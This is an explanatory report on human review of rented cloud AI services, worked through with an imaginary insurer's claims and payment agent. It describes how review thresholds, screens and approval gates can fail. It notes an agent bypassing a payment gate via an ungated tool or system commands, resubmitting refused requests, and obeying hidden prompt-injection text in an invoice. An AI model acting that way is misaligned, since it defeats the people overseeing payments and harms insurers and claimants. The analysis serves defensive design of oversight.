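# Human-in-the-loop governance of AI services from cloud providers: how it works and where it fails

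## What a human in the loop means when the AI is rented from a cloud provider

"Human in the loop" means that a case cannot proceed until a person has decided on it. Businesses and public bodies apply this arrangement to artificial intelligence that they rent, such as document readers, language models and other services that run in the data centres of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud. *Platform power in AI* (Luitse, 2024) cites a figure of 68% for these three providers' combined share of the world's cloud-computing market. Their customers often learn from the cloud company, a contract or a law that they should keep a human in the loop.

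When a company rents an AI model from a cloud provider, control over the outcome is split between them. The provider runs the model but never deals with the people whose cases it processes, and the customer who does deal with them cannot inspect the model's internals. The person who checks the output does so on a screen that someone else designed. Their review may change the decision, or it may only add a name and a time to a decision that would have been the same without it.

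### The parties, with an insurer as the example

A customer of an imaginary motor insurer scrapes a parked car, fills in a claim form and uploads it with the garage's invoice through the insurer's app. Amazon Textract, AWS's document-reading service, turns the pages into fields such as policy number, date and amount. The insurer's software sends doubtful readings to a claims clerk. An AI agent running in the same cloud then looks up the policy, checks the cover and pays the claim. Parts of this already exist. AWS says that nib Group, an Australian health fund that insures over 1.6 million people, uses Textract to automate its claims processing.

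Five parties have a stake in the claim, and their powers differ a good deal.

| Party | In the example | What they can see | What they can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | AWS | The inside of the document model | The model, its built-in safeguards, the settings on offer, the life of the service |
| Customer | The insurer | Extracted values, their scores, its own records, the agent's requests | When a person must look, what the screen shows, what the agent may do |
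| Reviewer | The claims clerk | Whatever the insurer puts on the screen | Whatever the buttons on it really do |
| End user | The driver with the app | The form and the insurer's answer | What goes into the form |
| Person affected | The owner of the scraped car | Whether the money arrives | Nothing directly; the owner can complain |

The driver is also affected, but the owner of the parked car never opened the app and may not know that software read the invoice.

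Luitse traced the three companies' AI services from 2017 to 2021 and found that customers could build on the ready-made models but could not view, evaluate or modify them. Textract is now a partial exception, because a customer can train an adapter for its own type of document with as few as ten samples, according to AWS's *Amazon Textract features*. The insurer can therefore improve how Textract reads its claim form, but it still cannot inspect the underlying model.

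The customer gets a confidence score from the provider. AWS's *Best Practices* for Textract defines this as a number from 0 to 100 that gives the probability that a prediction is correct. Microsoft's document service uses a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.95 means that a reading is likely correct 19 times out of 20, and Microsoft's *Interpret and improve accuracy and confidence scores* adds that some fields have no score. The customer picks the confidence threshold, the score below which a reading goes to a reviewer. AWS suggests that financial decisions might need a threshold of 90% or more, and that 50% might be enough for an archive of handwritten notes. The score applies only to whether the service read the document correctly, so a cleanly printed forgery may well score 99 out of 100.

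The cloud companies make customers responsible for human review. Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model* divides an AI service into a platform layer (the model and its safety controls), an application layer and a usage layer, and includes "the oversight you put in place" in the usage layer. AWS (2025) requires customers to implement "appropriate human oversight" when they use its AI for consequential decisions, and holds them and their end users responsible for every resulting decision. AWS also writes that its face-matching service returns a similarity score, and that the customer's workflow decides whether two faces match, using a threshold, human judgement or both.

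The review tool may also be rented. Amazon Augmented AI (A2I) sends a document processed by Textract to a reviewer when it meets conditions the customer has set, according to AWS's *Use Amazon Augmented AI with Amazon Textract*. The reviewers can be the customer's employees, an outside vendor's staff or workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Amazon closed A2I to new customers on 30 July 2026. It will keep the service running for existing customers but add no new features, according to AWS's *Using Amazon Augmented AI for Human Review*. The insurer in the example must therefore have signed up before then. It uses its own clerks as reviewers but depends on AWS to send them cases.

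### In, on and out of the loop

Risk-First's web guide *Human In The Loop* gives the usual three-way distinction. With a human in the loop, the machine stops and waits for approval. With a human on the loop, it carries on unless a supervisor steps in. With a human out of the loop, nobody can supervise the operation and intervene if it fails. Writing on military AI uses the same terms. In *Principles into Practice*, the human in the loop is a pilot who uses an AI system to identify a target and then explicitly authorises each stage of the engagement.

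An insurer can use all three arrangements. Payments above a certain sum wait for a clerk to approve them. Smaller ones go out automatically while a supervisor watches a list and can freeze the account. Overnight, when nobody watches the list, small payments go out with no effective human oversight. If the insurer said "We keep a human in the loop", that would be true of the large payments but misleading about the business as a whole. Having a supervisor on the loop also helps only if they can act before the harm is done, and a bank transfer may be hard to reverse.

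Looser definitions make this less clear. Stanford HAI's *What is Human-in-the-Loop?* covers any AI system that includes human feedback or intervention. In its notes on a speech-transcription service, AWS counts both reviewing individual transcripts and choosing an acceptable score on an automated test as ways for a customer to apply human judgement. The person who chose the score did exercise judgement, but never saw the claim that went through on the basis of that score, so under the strict definition no human was in the loop for that claim.

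### A prediction, an action or a change to the system

Reviewers also differ in what they review. The clerk who checks a Textract field is reviewing a prediction. She has a narrow question to answer, such as whether an invoice reads 1,480 or 7,480, and she can answer it from the page because the service can report where it found each value.

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps by calling software tools. A tool call is a request by the agent to run a function, such as issuing a payment or deleting a record. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a published specification for connecting language models to tools, describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them on its own. It recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call, but it doesn't prescribe how to ask the human. Someone reviewing a tool call has more to decide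 than the clerk with the invoice. Even if every field in a payment request is right, the reviewer must judge whether this sum should go to this account, on this claim, now.

People also approve changes to the system, such as a lower threshold, a new tool for the agent or a different model. One such approval affects every later claim. Whether this counts as oversight is debatable. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) counts adjusting parameters as a form of oversight but excludes engineering decisions, and a new threshold is close to the line between the two. Some changes never reach the insurer for approval, because the model belongs to AWS.

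### When review is real oversight

Sterz and colleagues, a group from computer science, psychology, philosophy and law who wrote with the EU's AI Act in view, start from what oversight is for. They take its main purpose to be the reduction of risk, and they ask what a person needs in order to achieve that. They arrive at four conditions, which they hold to be necessary and together sufficient:

- **Causal power.** The person can establish "a sufficient causal connection to the relevant aspect of the world", here the system or its effects.
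- **Epistemic access.** The person has "sufficient knowledge of their decision situation": what the system is doing, which interventions exist and what each would bring about.
- **Self-control.** The person can choose any of the courses open to them and carry it through, which takes a clear head and the ability to keep paying attention.
- **Fitting intentions.** The person wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for the other interests at stake.

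Review is real oversight when the reviewer can understand the case, has the power to change the outcome, has the time and attention to judge, and wants to judge well. Sterz and colleagues put attention under self-control, but they list time pressure as a threat to two other conditions, knowledge and, when the chance to override lasts only a split second, causal power.

A person with "pseudo-options" has no causal power. Sterz and colleagues give the examples of a stop button that does not work and a workplace that ignores the person's actions by default. However, a clerk who must write a report each time she overrules the machine still has the power to do so, though they suspect that some people in her position will let doubtful outputs pass. The same goes for a clerk whose manager judges her by the number of claims she closes. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which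 links the four conditions to research on job design, concedes that designers may not be able to keep out people with bad intentions, but says that a motivating job makes good intentions more likely.

Attention is harder to secure, because people become less attentive when a system works well. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Sterz and colleagues quote an older description from psychology, in which people use the output as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". They point out that the habit is partly rational, because a busy person is right to focus on other things when a system is nearly always correct. After a long period without bad consequences, the habit can become what psychologists call learned carelessness.

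These conditions come from argument rather than measurement, and according to the paper, much of the link between working conditions and effectiveness still needs empirical research. The word "sufficient" is also deliberately vague, since a factory robot and a university admissions tool call for different powers and knowledge. The test is therefore better at identifying a review step that cannot work as intended, because a condition is plainly missing, than at confirming that one works. Even if all four conditions seem to be present, the insurer still does not know how many bad payments its clerks will stop. An organisation chart can show only that a human is present, and *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026), an opinion piece by a social psychologist, warns policymakers against confusing "human presence with human judgment".

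### Two reviewers who each lack one condition

Suppose Textract gives the amount on an invoice a low confidence score, and the claim goes to a clerk. She notices that the invoice is for a van, while the claim concerns a small hatchback. She understands the problem, but her screen only lets her correct the amount and submit it, because the insurer built this step to check readings. She can write to her manager, but the agent pays within minutes. The payment is then recorded under her name, although she would have refused it. Sterz and colleagues require causal power for both effective oversight and moral responsibility, so on their account she neither oversees the payment effectively nor is morally responsible for it.

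Her understanding may not last either. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash. These feelings do not show that people without a choice would spot fewer errors. But a clerk who knows that her objections have no effect could plausibly stop looking for reasons to object over time.

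Her colleague has the opposite problem. He approves the agent's payments, and no money moves if he presses "reject". But his screen shows only the tool's name, "issue_payment", and two buttons, without the amount, the payee or the claim. The Model Context Protocol does not prohibit such a screen.

He can reject payments, but he has no information that would help him tell which ones are wrong. If 20 of every 1,000 requested payments are wrong and he rejects one request in ten, he will on average stop 2 of the 20 wrong payments and 98 of the 980 correct ones. His catch rate, the share of wrong payments he stops, is 10%, the same as his rejection rate, and he can raise it only by also holding up more people who are owed their money. Before long he will probably approve everything, and it would be hard to blame him given what he can see.

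The insurer can fix both steps without help from AWS. It has to hold the payment and give the first clerk a way to refuse it. It also has to show her colleague the amount, payee and invoice on the screen and give him time to read them.

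## Sending uncertain predictions to human reviewers

In document services, a prediction usually goes to a human reviewer only if its confidence score falls below a threshold. Amazon, Google and Microsoft each sold a tool that applied such a threshold. Google has withdrawn its tool, Microsoft has reportedly done the same, and Amazon no longer accepts new customers for its own. Any customer can still use the method by comparing scores with a threshold in its own software. The main weakness of the method is that reviewers do not see errors with high confidence scores, so they cannot stop them.

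### One claim form in Amazon Augmented AI

The driver's claim form has a box labelled "Repair cost" with 1,480 written in it. Amazon Textract pairs the label with the number and returns one confidence score for the pair and another for each word in it. Textract might give the digits a high score but the pairing a low one, because 1,480 could also belong to the box below.

A2I then checks these scores against the insurer's conditions. AWS's *JSON Schema for Human Loop Activation Conditions in Amazon Augmented AI* describes three kinds of condition for forms. A low-confidence condition sends a form to a reviewer when the score of a named field falls within a set range, and the customer can list other labels for the same field, such as "Cost of repair". A missing-field condition does so when Textract has not found the field. A sampling condition sends a random sample of forms, from 0.01% to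 100% of them, whatever their scores. One true condition is enough to trigger a review, and the customer can join conditions with "and" or "or".

Small differences in these rules change which claims a clerk sees. In one of AWS's examples, a pay slip goes to a reviewer only when the pair score for gross pay is below 60 and its word scores are also below 85. If the insurer copied that rule, a repair cost with a pair score of 40 and word scores of 99 would go through without review, although a pair score of 40 means that the pairing is probably wrong. To catch such cases, the insurer would need a separate condition for each score. Two other examples combine the same low-confidence condition for pay dates with the same 5% sample. The one that joins them with "or" sends a reviewer every doubtful pay date plus 5% of all other forms, while the one that joins them with "and" sends only 5% of the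 doubtful pay dates.

AWS's *Use Cases and Examples Using Amazon A2I* describes the built-in Textract integration as being for single-page documents. For a three-page garage invoice, the insurer would have to set up what AWS calls a custom task. A2I's activation conditions do not work for custom tasks, so the insurer's programmers would have to write the routing rule themselves.

The insurer also has to choose its reviewers. AWS's *Amazon Augmented AI FAQs* lists three groups, of which the insurer's own employees are the most likely to know what a motor policy covers. Outside vendors must pass a yearly security audit, bind their staff to confidentiality and prevent them from copying files. AWS removes a vendor from its marketplace within 24 hours if it fails these standards. The rules protect the driver's data, but none sets a minimum share of errors that the vendor's staff must find.

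The third choice was Mechanical Turk, which Amazon set to close on 30 September 2026, according to a notice quoted by FlowingData. That presumably leaves A2I's existing customers with employees and vendors. TechRadar's *AWS is shutting down Mechanical Turk* reports that some insurance and travel firms still relied on the service's workers and were looking for replacements. It is unclear how much human judgement these firms were getting, because a 2023 study cited in The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"* found that many crowdworkers were using language models.

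The clerk sees different information depending on why the form was sent to her. If a low-confidence condition triggered the review, AWS's standard screen shows her only the fields that met it. For example, if the repair cost scored low and the date scored 97, she checks only the cost, even if the date is wrong. If a missing field triggered the review, A2I leaves out all of Textract's readings, and she has to find the label and value herself. If the form was picked purely at random, she sees every label-value pair that Textract found. An insurer that designs its own screen has to add Textract's readings to it, or she will see only the document.

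When she submits her answer, A2I saves it in a storage location that the insurer chose during set-up. The insurer's software has to fetch the answer and use it. There is a human in the loop only if the insurer's own code makes the payment agent wait for that answer, which A2I does not do for it. Otherwise, the agent can pay on Textract's original reading while the form is still in the queue, and her correction is saved after the money has left.

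### Google's and Microsoft's versions

Google's tool for its Document AI service worked similarly. Google Cloud's *Human-in-the-Loop Overview* describes confidence thresholds that limit how many documents go to people, and reviewers from the customer or a partner who correct the data before business software uses it. Google Cloud also rented out reviewers based in India, while it stored the data in the United States or the European Union. Google advertised screen features that cut the time spent on each document, and managers received efficiency statistics for each reviewer. Such statistics might not distinguish careful reviewers from careless ones who work equally fast.

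Microsoft built its review tool for Azure Content Moderator, a service that scans text, images and video for offensive material. Microsoft's *What is Content Moderator?* describes the tool as a web-based interface for human moderators. *Protect Web Apps Using Microsoft Content Moderator*, by two Microsoft employees, Van De Bospoort and Jagtap (2017), explains it with an imaginary chatbot that people send pictures to. Each picture gets a score from 0 to 1 for how sexual it is. The bot allows pictures that score below 0.7 and blocks those above 0.9, and reviewers decide on the ones in between.

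With two thresholds, the software makes the final decision at both ends of the scale. If a harmless picture scores 0.95, the software blocks it without anyone looking at it. If the insurer used the same design to decide claims, it would automatically refuse some claims as well as pay others, and its clerks would see neither group.

Moderators view a screen of pictures at a time and tag the ones that break the rules. After moving on, they have a few seconds to go back. The tool then sends the moderator's name, the time and the tags to the customer's software. A picture without a tag counts as acceptable, so the record looks the same whether the moderator studied the picture or skipped it.

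Van De Bospoort and Jagtap also warn that mismatched thresholds can let pictures bypass the reviewers. If a picture does not qualify for review, the customer's software has to determine whether it scored high or low, so it needs its own copy of the review tool's thresholds. For example, if a manager lowers the upper limit from 0.9 to 0.8 in the review tool but not in the app, a picture with a score of 0.85 skips review because the tool treats it as a clear case for blocking, but the app publishes it because its score is below 0.9.

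All these thresholds are only examples. In another tutorial, Microsoft flags pictures as "adult" when they score above 0.4 and as "racy" when they score above 0.3. A customer has to find its own threshold by counting the errors above and below it.

### How many errors the clerks never see

In this hypothetical example, the insurer receives 10,000 forms a day, and 1,200 of them fall below its confidence threshold. Of these, 15% contain an error, and the clerks catch 80% of the errors. The other 8,800 forms go through without review, and 0.5% of them are wrong. Then a new form layout raises the error rate among the unreviewed forms to 3% and changes nothing else.

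| Per day (invented figures) | Old layout | New layout |
|---|---|---|
| Forms sent to clerks | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Wrong forms among them | 180 | 180 |
| Errors the clerks catch | 144 | 144 |
| Errors the clerks miss | 36 | 36 |
| Forms passed without review | 8,800 | 8,800 |
| Errors nobody was shown | 44 | 264 |
| All errors left | 80 | 300 |

Even under the old layout, more than half of the remaining errors never reached a clerk, so better training could remove at most the 36 that clerks miss. Under the new layout, the number of remaining errors nearly quadruples, but the clerks review the same number of forms, find the same number of errors and still catch 80% of the errors in the forms they review. The share of all errors they stop falls from 64% to 32%, which a manager who looks only at the review queue would not notice.

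The insurer could raise the threshold, but each further error would take more work to find. Suppose that, under the old layout, a higher threshold sends the clerks another 1,800 forms, which include 30 of the 44 unseen errors. At the same catch rate, the clerks would stop 24 more errors, or one for every 75 extra forms, compared with about one for every eight in the original queue. They would also have two and a half times as much to read, which can wear down attention. If their catch rate fell below about 69%, they would stop fewer errors in total than they did with the shorter queue.

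### Calibration and the confident error

A threshold is only useful if the scores mean something. Scores are calibrated when they match how often the readings are right: of all readings with a score of 90, 90% should be correct. For a score *s* between 0 and 100, this is

P(correct | score = *s*) = *s*/100.

The insurer can test this by collecting readings with similar scores and comparing them with the original forms. If it checks 1,000 readings that scored about 95, it should find about 50 errors. If it finds 120, the scores are too high in that range. AWS defines the score as a probability, but this holds for the insurer's claim forms only if the scores are calibrated on them.

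Scores can also be accurate on average but wrong for one type of form. For example, another 1,000 readings might all have a score of 98, with 900 from the old layout and 100 from the new one. If 9 of the old-layout readings and 11 of the new-layout readings are wrong, the 20 errors match the 2% error rate that the score implies. A check on the whole batch would therefore miss that the error rate is 1% on the old layout and 11% on the new one.

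With well-calibrated scores, the insurer can estimate how many confident errors to expect, but those errors still occur. If readings with a score of 98 are wrong 2% of the time, all of those errors pass a threshold of 90. Errors also add up across a form, because each score covers one field while the insurer pays on the whole claim. If a form has ten fields, each with a 99% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. Nearly one such form in ten therefore contains an error, even though every field scores well above the threshold.

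Confident errors escape review because the model that makes the mistake also produces the score used to decide whether anyone checks it. On a new layout, Textract might read every digit correctly but attach the excess (the part of the bill that the driver pays) to the label "Repair cost". If both scores are high, the error does not trigger the low-confidence condition. It does not trigger the missing-field condition either, because Textract found a value for the field.

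Simple business rules can catch some of these errors. AWS lets A2I customers write rules for sending predictions to review, at least in custom tasks. The insurer could check whether the lines on an invoice add up to the total, or whether the repair costs more than the car is worth. A form that fails such a check would go to a clerk even if every field scored 99. But these rules catch only errors that somebody anticipated.

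### What a 2% sample would reveal

A random sample can turn up errors that nobody anticipated. If the insurer has people check 2% of the 8,800 forms passed each day, they look at 176. With the old layout, they should find slightly less than one error a day on average, and none on about four days in ten. With the new layout, they should find about five a day.

That difference is large enough to notice quickly. Suppose the insurer investigates whenever a day's sample contains four or more errors. If its checkers catch every error, the new layout would trigger an investigation on more than three days in four, while the old one would cause a false alarm on roughly one day in 80. Measuring the ordinary error rate takes longer. A month's sample of 5,280 forms would contain about 26 errors, enough to estimate the true rate at between roughly 0.3% and 0.7%.

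The sample prevents very few bad payments because it catches only about one of the 44 errors on an ordinary day. It changes outcomes only if someone acts on the result, for example by sending every form with the new layout to the clerks until Textract reads it properly. The sample can also miss a problem confined to a few forms. If 200 of the passed forms have an unusual layout, only four of them are sampled each day. Even if 10% of those forms contained errors, the checkers would find one only every two or three days, so the insurer should sample new layouts more heavily.

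AWS's documentation has an example for sampling confident readings, but the code does not match the description. According to the description, the example sends reviewers 5% of pay dates whose scores are all above 90. The code instead requires the pair score to be *below* 90, and it would not run as printed because it lacks a comma. A customer who fixed only the comma would leave out the most confident pairings, which the sample is meant to test. Even as described, the example leaves pay dates that score between 60 and 90 without review. Resubmitting a form does not give it another chance of selection, because A2I repeats its first sampling decision for the same input.

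### How the three companies wound these tools down

Microsoft's review tool was apparently the first to be retired. *What is Azure Content Moderator Service?*, Palani's post on a developers' forum, repeats an announcement that Microsoft would retire the tool on 31 December 2021 and leave the automatic moderation of text, images and video unaffected. The date rests on this secondhand copy, which gives no reason for the retirement and mentions no replacement. Microsoft's later description of the service, *What is Azure Content Moderator?*, lists only automated functions, which is consistent with the retirement.

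Microsoft has since declared the rest of Content Moderator obsolete and will retire it on 15 March 2027. It recommends Azure AI Content Safety, which it says has more advanced features and better performance. Those are reasons to use the newer detection service, but they don't explain why Microsoft closed the review tool. Microsoft's summary of the replacement mentions automatic detection and customised workflows but no screen for human reviewers.

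Microsoft has also tried using a language model as the reviewer. In a limited preview, customers gave GPT-4 their guidelines and some examples, and it sorted content that Content Safety had already flagged. Microsoft's *Auto Reviewer API Gated Preview Documentation* says that human review is common at this stage but that relying purely on people "is not scalable" and causes delay. It claims that the model matches human accuracy but gives no figures. A customer that replaced its moderators with this service would have a second automated check and no human in the loop.

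Google Cloud declared its Human-in-the-Loop tool obsolete on 16 January 2024 and made it unavailable after 16 January 2025. It gives no reason in its notice and recommends that customers work with a certified partner such as Devoteam, Searce or Quantiphi. When a customer asked on Google's forum what to use instead, the reply listed the same three firms and called human review "crucial for production-grade Document AI pipelines" (GS_23, *HITL alternative?*).

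Amazon closed A2I to new customers on 30 July 2026, along with several related tools, according to Classmethod (2026). One was Model Monitor, which checks whether a customer's own models or their data have changed since launch. AWS says only that it decided to close A2I "after careful consideration", and it names no replacement in its notice. It promises existing customers further work on security and availability. A competitor of the insurer that starts today has to build the routing, the review screen and the random sample itself or buy them from another company.

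## Pausing an agent until a person approves

An approval gate pauses an agent until someone approves or rejects a tool call. AWS, Microsoft and Google all offer software for building one. The software holds the tool call until an answer arrives, but the customer has to arrange most of the review, including who does it, what they see and what happens when nobody answers.

An instruction such as "ask a clerk before you pay" may not stop an agent, because language models do not always follow instructions. *How to force your custom agent to stop and seek human approval* (2026) warns that telling an agent to stop for input "doesn't guarantee it happens". A gate is more reliable because it runs in ordinary software outside the model. In *I tried out the Human in the Loop handler for Strands Agents*, Jinno (2026) tested a gate in AWS's open-source toolkit for building agents. Jinno instructed the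 model to finish its tasks without asking the user for confirmation, but the toolkit still stopped the model before it could delete a file.

### One payment, step by step

The insurer hosts its agent on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore. It uses AgentCore's harness, the software that runs the model in a loop, carries out its tool calls and stores the state of the task. The harness has been generally available since 17 June 2026, according to AWS's *AgentCore harness in now generally available* (2026). To put a gate on payments, the insurer registers "issue_payment" as an inline function, which AWS's *Tools* defines as a tool that the customer's own software runs instead of the harness. AWS recommends this method for human approvals. The payment for the scraped car then goes through six steps:

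1. The agent proposes a tool call. After looking up the policy, the model produces a request to run "issue_payment" with a claim number, the garage's bank account and an amount of 1,480. No money has moved, because the request is only text until some software acts on it.
2. The harness pauses. It passes the request and its ID to the insurer's software, and keeps the unfinished call in its stored record of the session.
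3. The insurer's software notifies a clerk. It saves the documents she will need and puts the request in her queue.
4. The clerk compares the request with the documents and approves or rejects it.
5. The agent resumes. If the clerk approved, the insurer's software makes the payment and sends the result to the harness with the same request ID and session ID. If she rejected the request, the software makes no payment and sends back a message that she refused. The model continues from there.
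6. The insurer's software writes a log entry. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, a guide for customers, recommends recording the reviewer's identity, the times of the notification and the answer, the action, the decision and any escalation to someone else.

AWS's software pauses the agent and accepts the reviewer's answer. The insurer has to program everything in between, as well as the payment and the log entry.

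The insurer also has to put the gate on the payment itself. AWS's documentation gives an example of an inline function, "approve_purchase", that the model calls to request approval. If the insurer copied this example and also gave the agent an ordinary payment tool, the model could pay without requesting approval. The agent might also get around the gate by running system commands, because the harness includes a tool for this unless the customer removes it.

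An agent may also repeat a request after a person rejects it. When Jinno rejected a deletion, the toolkit cancelled it, and the model replied with another request for permission. This is only a nuisance in a chat, but a claims agent might resubmit a refused payment, and the new request could reach a clerk who doesn't know about the refusal. The insurer's software should therefore record each refusal on the claim and show it with any later request.

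The insurer could also pay the garage twice. The harness ignores duplicate answers, so a clerk who clicks "approve" twice cannot make the agent resume twice. But the insurer's software makes the payment before it reports back to the harness, so it needs its own check for duplicate payments.

### The approval features and their current status

Amazon Bedrock Agents, AWS's older service for building agents, has two approval features. User confirmation pauses the agent before it runs a particular function so the user can approve or reject the call. Return of control gives the customer's application the whole tool call, and the application can change the parameters before it runs the function itself. AWS's *Implement human-in-the-loop confirmation with Amazon Bedrock Agents* illustrates both with an employee who asks an agent for three days off. User confirmation shows the employee the request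 and two buttons, while return of control provides a form where the employee can correct a start date that falls on a Sunday.

If people can edit a request after the agent has checked it, the check may no longer apply. In AWS's example, the agent confirms that the employee has enough leave for three days, but the employee could then change the number to 100. The agent does not check the new number, so only the application can reject it. If a clerk at the insurer typed 14,800 instead of 1,480, the agent's earlier check of the cover would not catch the error.

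Both features are optional. Developers switch on user confirmation for individual actions, according to AWS's *Get user confirmation before invoking action group function*. Return of control applies to a whole group of actions, so the insurer would have to group payments separately from policy look-ups that need no approval.

AWS now calls the service Bedrock Agents Classic and closed it to new customers on 30 July 2026. Existing customers can keep using it, but AWS will add no new features, according to *Amazon Bedrock Agents Classic maintenance mode*. Inline functions in AgentCore replace return of control. AWS's comparison of the two services has no separate entry for user confirmation, so a new customer would presumably use an inline function for yes-or-no questions too.

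AWS's third option is a callback in Step Functions, a service that runs the steps of a workflow in a fixed order. When the workflow reaches an approval step, it issues a unique code, called a task token, and pauses. A reviewer answers in a separate application, which returns the token with a message that the task succeeded or failed. AWS recommends this option when the reviewer and the agent's user are different people.

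Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building agents, has a "require_approval" setting for tools that an agent reaches through the Model Context Protocol. The samples in Microsoft's *Connect agents to Model Context Protocol servers* set it to "always", so every call to the server needs an answer to an approval request. Foundry sends the request to the customer's application, which replies with a yes or no and the request's ID.

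Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents and automated workflows, has two more options. With a request for information, a workflow stops and emails a form to one or more reviewers. Microsoft's *Introducing request for information in Copilot Studio agent flows* (2025) announced this feature as a preview. Multistage approvals, formerly called advanced approvals, send a request through several reviewers in turn. According to a Microsoft notice on itelio's website, the feature was due to leave preview on 15 October 2025. The customer has to add either feature to a workflow before it takes effect.

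Google's version, tool confirmation, is part of its Agent Development Kit (ADK), a toolkit for programming agents. Google still described it as experimental in June 2026. It is off unless the developer turns it on for a tool, either for every call or only under certain conditions, such as a reimbursement of more than 1,000. Google's *Get action confirmation for ADK Tools* also describes an advanced version in which the reviewer fills in values. In one example, a manager can approve three days of leave when an employee asks for five, and the code caps the approved days at the number requested.

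| Feature | Who approves | What the reviewer sees | If nobody answers | Who builds the screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS user confirmation | The agent's user | Function name and parameters, as the customer displays them | The customer's application has to handle it | The customer |
| AWS return of control and inline functions | Anyone the customer chooses | The same, plus anything the customer adds | The customer's application has to handle it | The customer |
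| AWS Step Functions callback | Usually a separate reviewer | Whatever the customer puts in the message or application | The workflow waits until a time limit, if the customer set one | The customer |
| Microsoft Foundry | Anyone the customer chooses | Server, tool name and arguments, if the customer displays them | The tool call does not run | The customer |
| Copilot Studio request for information | Named reviewers; the first answer counts | A message and questions written by the customer | The workflow waits | Microsoft supplies the form; the customer fills it with questions |
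| Copilot Studio multistage approvals | Named reviewers at each stage | Details chosen by the customer | The workflow waits | Microsoft, in Teams, Outlook and Power Automate |
| Google tool confirmation | The user, another person or another system | A yes-or-no question, or a message with values to fill in | The tool stays paused | Google supplies a basic dialog box; the customer builds anything else |

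For most of these features, the customer has to build the approval screen. AWS says both Bedrock Agents features rely on the customer's application to provide it. In its Python sample for Foundry, Microsoft uses a plain text window where the user enters "y" or "N", and tells developers in a code comment to "implement your own approval UX and policy" (UX, or user experience, here means the approval screen).

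Copilot Studio gives customers the most help, because reviewers can answer in programs they already use. But customers still have to choose the reviewers and write the questions. They may also have to build their own log of decisions and procedure for requests that nobody answers, as a tutorial by Adam the Automator has readers do.

### When the requester is also the reviewer

AWS recommends user confirmation as a defence against prompt injection, in which a document or web page contains instructions that an agent follows. For example, a garage's invoice might contain hidden text that tells the insurer's agent to pay a different account. AWS says its agent would comply. If the agent had to ask the driver first, and the driver saw the account number, he could refuse.

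Asking the driver to confirm the payment protects him from a mistake by the agent, but it doesn't protect the insurer from fraud by the driver. If he had added 500 to the invoice himself, he would happily confirm the payment. He would have the power to stop it and would know it was wrong, but he would lack what Sterz and colleagues call fitting intentions. The insurer needs one of its own employees to approve the payment, and that employee should not be the person who entered the claim.

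One of Google's example agents reimburses expenses and tells users that amounts above 1,000 need a manager's approval, but its code does not check who gives that approval. If the employee who wants the money presses "Confirm", the tool reports that the reimbursement was "approved by manager and processed". The code also does not handle refusals separately, so a "no" would lead to another request. A developer who copied this example would get a record of a manager's approval even if no manager had seen the request.

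The sample workflow in AWS's *Deploying a workflow that waits for human approval in Step Functions* has a similar flaw. It sends approval requests to an email address that the customer enters during set-up, and anyone who has the link in the email can approve without logging in. The workflow then records that the person at the preset address approved the task, even if a colleague clicked the link in a forwarded copy. Some email security systems open links to check them, and one of these might approve a payment before anyone has read the message.

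The sample is meant to teach developers how the pause works, and its approval step leads to no real action. But an insurer that used it to approve payments could not prove who had approved them. AWS advises customers to have reviewers answer through an application that holds the necessary credentials and records each reviewer's identity. The insurer could require its clerks to log in to that application and set it to reject any answer from the person who submitted the claim.

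Microsoft lets customers send a request for information to several reviewers, but the workflow uses whichever answer arrives first, so the extra reviewers don't provide a second opinion. If one assessor replies after ten seconds and another studies the photographs for ten minutes, the workflow uses the ten-second reply.

Multistage approvals do require more than one decision. In an example from Microsoft's *Advanced approvals in agent flows (preview)*, customer service approves a request first, and an adjuster must then approve it if it meets certain conditions. During the preview, Microsoft did not allow the same person to approve at two stages. It listed this as a limitation, but the rule would be a useful safeguard for an insurer. It would not stop the person who submitted the claim from approving it at one of the stages.

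### What the reviewer sees

AWS warns customers against showing reviewers only the proposed action, because this turns "review into a formality". It recommends also showing the agent's reasoning, its sources and the possible consequences. Yet user confirmation and return of control pass on little more than the function's name and parameters. The sample email for Step Functions contains only the name of the workflow run and links to approve or reject it, so a clerk who received it would not know the amount, the payee or the claim.

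Microsoft's samples are inconsistent too. Microsoft tells developers to review a tool's name and arguments before approving a call. The Python sample prints both, but the C# and TypeScript samples leave out the arguments. If the insurer copied either of those two, its clerk would see "issue_payment" without an amount and, like the clerk in the first section, could reject the payment but would have no way to tell whether it was wrong.

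Even a full list of arguments may not be enough. Suppose the clerk sees this:

issue_payment (claim: M-20417, account: 5530 1182, amount: 1480)

She can tell that the amount is plausible for a scraped door, but she has to search for the claim in another program to find out whether the account belongs to the garage, whether the invoice is for the right car and whether the insurer has already paid it. If she has 200 requests to get through, she may not do that every time.

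A better screen would show the invoice next to the request, with the registration numbers from the policy and the invoice side by side. It would also show whether the account number matches the one on file for the garage, and list any earlier payments on the claim. The insurer already has this data, so none of this needs a language model.

AWS suggests saving this material before notifying the reviewer, then showing it in the application where she answers. If she answers by email, the customer can include a link to the material that expires after a short time. AWS also says the screen should highlight the main facts so that reviewers don't have to read raw logs.

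The agent's reasoning deserves less weight than the documents. If the agent has mistaken the excess for the repair cost, its explanation will probably repeat the mistake and may make it sound convincing. The insurer could put the invoice at the top of the screen, above the agent's explanation.

A form that asks for information can make it harder to approve without looking. In Microsoft's example of an insurance claim, the workflow asks an assessor for a damage assessment, a repair estimate or links to photographs, none of which the assessor can supply by pressing "yes". The insurer could do the same at its payment gate by having the clerk type the amount from the invoice before she sees the agent's proposed payment. If the two amounts differed, the software would hold the payment. This would add time to each claim, so it may be worthwhile only for large ones.

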